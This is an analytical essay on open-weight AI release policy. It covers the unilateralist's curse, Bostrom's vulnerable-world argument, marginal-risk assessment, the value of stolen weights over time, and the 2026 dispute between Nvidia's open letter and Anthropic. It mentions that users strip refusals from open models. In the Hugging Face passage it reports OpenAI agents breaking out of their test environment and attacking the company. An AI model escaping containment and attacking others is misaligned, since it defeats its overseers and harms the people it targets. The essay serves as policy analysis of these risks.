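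Bostrom and colleagues raise an objection to their own proposal. Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, which revealed how badly the Vietnam War was going for the United States, but most of the other people with access to them would presumably have voted against leaking them. Bostrom and colleagues reply that people may remember successes better than failures, and that a vote could include outsiders, who might have supported Ellsberg. *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good* emphasizes their admission that history doesn't clearly support conformity.

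The objection is strong for whistle-blowing but weaker for releasing weights. Ellsberg told the public what its government was doing, much as an insider might reveal how a company treats its models. Weights give people a new ability as well as information. Releasing them is closer to what the magazine *The Progressive* did. Its staff worked out and published how a hydrogen bomb works because they thought nuclear secrecy was fuelling the Cold War, though they knew this might help other countries build one.

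*Rational unilateralists aren't so cursed* argues that it is a mistake to think the unilateralist's curse affects every kind of agent. Someone who recognises the situation can allow for it, as Bostrom and colleagues also say. In their model, the bar for acting should be almost twice as high with four people as with two. But this helps only if people consider who else could have acted. Presser put his copy of LLaMA online in the middle of a party, and probably didn't consider this.

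### A few people with unusual motives

The curse is a problem even among well-meaning people, but not everyone means well. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, Bostrom argues that for any action, however immoral or self-defeating, a small fraction of people would choose to take it. He is concerned with technologies that would let one person destroy a city or worse. People might use one out of ideological hatred, revenge or delusion, to extort money, or just to see what happened. He thinks it plausible that more than one person in a million would do it and that no punishment would deter them.

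At a rate of exactly one in a million, a company with 500 authorised staff would have about a 0.05 per cent chance of employing such a person, while a model with 100 million users would have about 100 of them. A safeguard that seems adequate for a small group may therefore fail once everyone has the weights.

Persuading people to be less hostile would help only a little. Bostrom estimates that halving the number of people willing to cause mass destruction would reduce the risk from this kind of technology by only 5 or 10 per cent. Nobody knows how destructive the technology would be, or therefore whether a catastrophe would take one attacker, a hundred or ten thousand. Halving the number of attackers prevents a catastrophe only if the remaining half is too few to cause it. If one attacker is enough, for example, reducing the number from a hundred to fifty doesn't prevent it.

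Bostrom is more optimistic about the period when only a few specialists can use a dangerous technology, because screening the people who get access can meaningfully reduce the risk and gives governments time to prepare other defences. A closed model's weights are in a similar position while only a few hundred employees can reach them. Screening those employees no longer protects the weights after a leak or an open release.

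This argument depends on what the model can do, because the few users who want to do serious harm matter little if the model can't help them. Bostrom leaves open whether a technology that lets individuals cause such destruction will ever exist, and there is no public evidence that any current open-weight model is such a technology.

It is safe to assume that somebody will do the milder acts. If 10,000 people can remove a model's refusals and each has a 0.1 per cent chance of doing so and posting the result, the chance that at least one does is over 99.9 per cent. Peter Garraghan, Mindgard's founder, told CBS News that every open-weight model already has a version altered in this way. A developer that publishes weights should therefore assume that it is also publishing an uncensored model, even if its own version refuses some requests.

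### Marginal risk

An uncensored model may still add little to what people could do already, in which case its marginal risk is low. The NTIA report used marginal risk to assess open release, counting a risk as marginal only if it met three conditions:

- Publishing the weights makes the risk greater than it would be if the same kind of model stayed closed.
- The risk is greater than that from smaller AI models and from other technology, such as search engines.
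- The risk comes from future models and goes beyond that from weights already in circulation.

NTIA assessed benefits in the same way. For example, someone who runs a model on their own computer can use it on medical records without sending them to the developer, a benefit that a closed model can't easily match.

This approach guards against panic about information that anyone could find in a library. But it can be too lenient, because it has the same moving baseline as Anthropic's severity scale. NTIA anticipated this and wrote that the existence of equally unsafe systems doesn't make it wise to distribute another one.

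NTIA also recognised that evidence would tend to come too late. Most research tests models that are already public, so it can't measure what a future release would add. By the time researchers find a danger serious enough to justify keeping a model's weights closed, the developer may already have published them.

NTIA (2024) recommended that the government monitor the risks but not restrict open weights yet. Officials would collect evidence, set thresholds in advance and consider restrictions if a model crossed them. This was reasonable in July 2024, when the best open models could do much less than today's.

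The Trump administration also supports open weights, though it worries about Chinese ones. In August it planned to exempt lower-cost open models from a voluntary review of advanced AI, according to *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost 'open' models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026). But price is a poor guide to danger, as Moonshot's Kimi K3 approached the performance of leading American models at a fraction of the cost, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026). An exemption based on what a model can do would be safer.

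The administration has also considered sanctions against Chinese developers that it accuses of improper distillation. The Straits Times' *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use* reports that officials have discussed making American companies disclose when they use Chinese models, but have stopped short of restricting those models. Airbnb, for instance, uses Alibaba's Qwen for customer service. Disclosure might embarrass such a company into switching, but it wouldn't stop criminals from using the models, because they wouldn't disclose it.

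On 24 November a White House official told Reuters that the administration's policy was "strong support" for open-weight models (The Straits Times, *Jensen Huang’s return to Nvidia brings open-weight AI debate to forefront*). In June the same administration had imposed export controls on Fable 5, a closed model, over a jailbreak that may have added nothing to what weaker models could do. Those controls took effect within hours because Anthropic could comply with them, but no developer could obey a similar order about weights it had already published. Khawam (2026) argues in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that export controls can still work after publication, but only if the government applies them at the right points. Chips are one possible point, since people need them to run a model no matter where they got it.

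### How long a theft or leak would matter

If open-weight models soon match a stolen one, the theft adds to the danger only until they do. How long that takes depends on how far open models trail closed ones.

Rough estimates from 2026 suggest a gap of months. In July Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that distillation can bring the best Chinese models to within "a few months" of the best American ones (Anthropic). He was comparing countries, but many of the best Chinese models have open weights. He was also arguing for action against distillation, so he had a reason to stress how much it helps.

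The gap also varies by task. Moonshot says Kimi K3 still trails the top models from Anthropic and OpenAI overall, but did better than Fable 5 at rebuilding software projects from scratch. Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June, and Moonshot was due to publish Kimi K3's weights on 27 July, so by Moonshot's account the gap on that task was at most seven weeks. It may not have been as short for finding obscure security flaws or for dangerous biology.

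A thief might also take a model before the public has heard of it. Suppose open models match a company's new model six months after it is finished. Someone who steals the model after one month has a five-month lead over open models. If the company releases the model in the fourth month and the thief takes it in the fifth, the lead is only one month. The newest internal models therefore need the most protection.

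A lead of a few months could still let attackers do lasting damage. A thief who published Mythos Preview's weights in the first week would have eliminated the head start that Anthropic had given defenders to fix flaws in their software. Those flaws would eventually have become easier for everyone to find, but attackers might have used them by then.

For older models such as GPT-4o, the period may already be over, at least as far as hacking and biological attack are concerned.

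The gap could also widen if open-weight developers stopped publishing their most dangerous models or filtered out the relevant knowledge. A stolen closed model might then have no public equivalent for years, so limits on open release would make it more important to guard closed weights. If open models caught up completely, stealing weights would hardly affect misuse, but only because everyone would already have the same abilities.

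### The 2026 dispute over open weights

The argument over open release intensified in July 2026, after Moonshot announced Kimi K3 and reports spread that the White House might ban Chinese open-weight models. On 24 July Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, shared an open letter urging the US government not to restrict open weights. Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026) includes the full text and reports more than 270 signatories by 3 August.

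The letter argues that open weights let small companies and universities use advanced AI without paying the highest prices, and that customers who hold their own copy can't be trapped with one supplier. It warns that relying on a few closed models creates single points of failure. It admits that open weights carry "real and distinct risks", because the developer loses control and altered copies are hard to trace. But it says defenders need models comparable to those attackers use, and that outsiders can find and fix faults in a model they can examine.

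Many signatories would profit from this. Open models increase demand for Nvidia's chips, and some of the companies that signed use Chinese open models themselves. Self-interest explains the signatures of OpenAI and Google less well, because, as Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026) points out, they depend on selling access to closed models. But the letter does not ask any company to publish its best model, so they could sign it and still keep theirs closed.

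#### Hugging Face's defence

The letter's supporters could point to a recent example. That month, Hugging Face had turned to open-weight models when closed ones blocked its analysis of the attack by OpenAI's agents. *Chinese GLM-5.2 steals the spotlight after Hugging Face breach* (Udinmwen, 2026) identifies one of these models as GLM-5.2, from the Chinese developer Zhipu, and credits it with containing the attack. CBS News says only that open-weight models helped with the investigation.

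This is good evidence that a defender can need a model that no outside company can switch off or restrict. It also supports the letter's warning about closed models, because the attackers were closed models that had broken out of their developer's test environment. But it doesn't show that defenders need the most powerful models to have open weights. GLM-5.2 was useful even though it was probably less capable than the unreleased OpenAI model that took part in the attack. Closed developers could also solve much of the problem by approving trusted defenders in advance, although a company under attack might not have time to apply.

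#### Anthropic and the critics

Anthropic was the only leading American developer that declined to sign. Amodei replied that Anthropic had never advocated banning open weights, and he called models without dangerous capabilities "a public good". He argued that barring American companies from using Chinese models would target the wrong people, since attackers are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses. He wanted mandatory safety tests for every sufficiently capable model, open or closed, as well as tighter controls on chips and action against large-scale distillation.

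Anthropic sells access to closed models, so its position also suits its business. The tests it favours would be harder for an open-weight model to pass, because testers would have to consider what people could do after removing its refusals. But this fairly reflects the risk, and Amodei would exempt less capable models. The greater weakness is that the tests would have to apply worldwide. Amodei accepts that even the Chinese government would have to take part, and hopes it would see preventing biological weapons as in its interest.

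Amodei disagreed with the letter's claim that broad access helps defenders more than attackers. He gave the example of a model that could help someone quickly turn a virus into a weapon using widely available materials. Producing and distributing a defence could take years, even if the same model helped to design it. The Center for AI Safety makes a similar argument about vaccines and concludes that attackers generally have the advantage.

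Both sides may be right, because Hugging Face's experience is about computer security and the critics' best example is about biology. A software company can repair a flaw once and send the update to millions of computers, but nobody can make people immune to a disease that quickly. Even in computer security, attackers may have the advantage where hospitals or power companies are slow to install repairs. A sensible policy could allow open models that are good at finding software flaws while keeping dangerous knowledge of biology out of them.

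Brookings' *Why open-weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* (2026) argues that open-weight systems are not inherently less secure than closed ones. This is true for the business using the model, which can keep its data on its own machines and study the model's behaviour, but less convincing for everyone else, who can't rely on the developer to notice or stop misuse.

Developers can also choose an option between keeping weights closed and giving them to everyone. One that NTIA describes is limiting access to approved researchers. Meta tried this with LLaMA, which leaked in about a week. Another is staged release, in which a developer gradually widens access and looks for problems at each stage. The developer could keep the model on its own servers during the early stages, so that the model could still be withdrawn.

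### When motive changes the risk

Motive matters most while few people have access to a model's weights. If 50 employees can copy the weights and good security keeps out nearly everyone else, whether anyone copies them depends largely on those employees' beliefs and loyalties.

Motive also influences which model a person takes. A former user who misses GPT-4o wants that model and has no use for a more powerful one. A spy or criminal wants the most capable model available. If the former user and the spy both succeeded, the spy would usually create much more danger, even if they had broken the same law in the same way.

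What the person does next can matter even more. Someone who finds a way into a restricted model might report it, build websites with the model, or use the model to attack a bank. If they keep the method to themselves, the harm depends mainly on what they want and what the model can do. The same is true of a thief who keeps the stolen weights secret.

Once a model's weights are public, the risk depends on everyone who downloads them, and the intentions of the person who released them matter very little. An employee might publish a model because they believe in free information or want to save it from deletion, and would be horrified if anyone used it to make a weapon. But spies and criminals who could not have stolen the model themselves can now download it.
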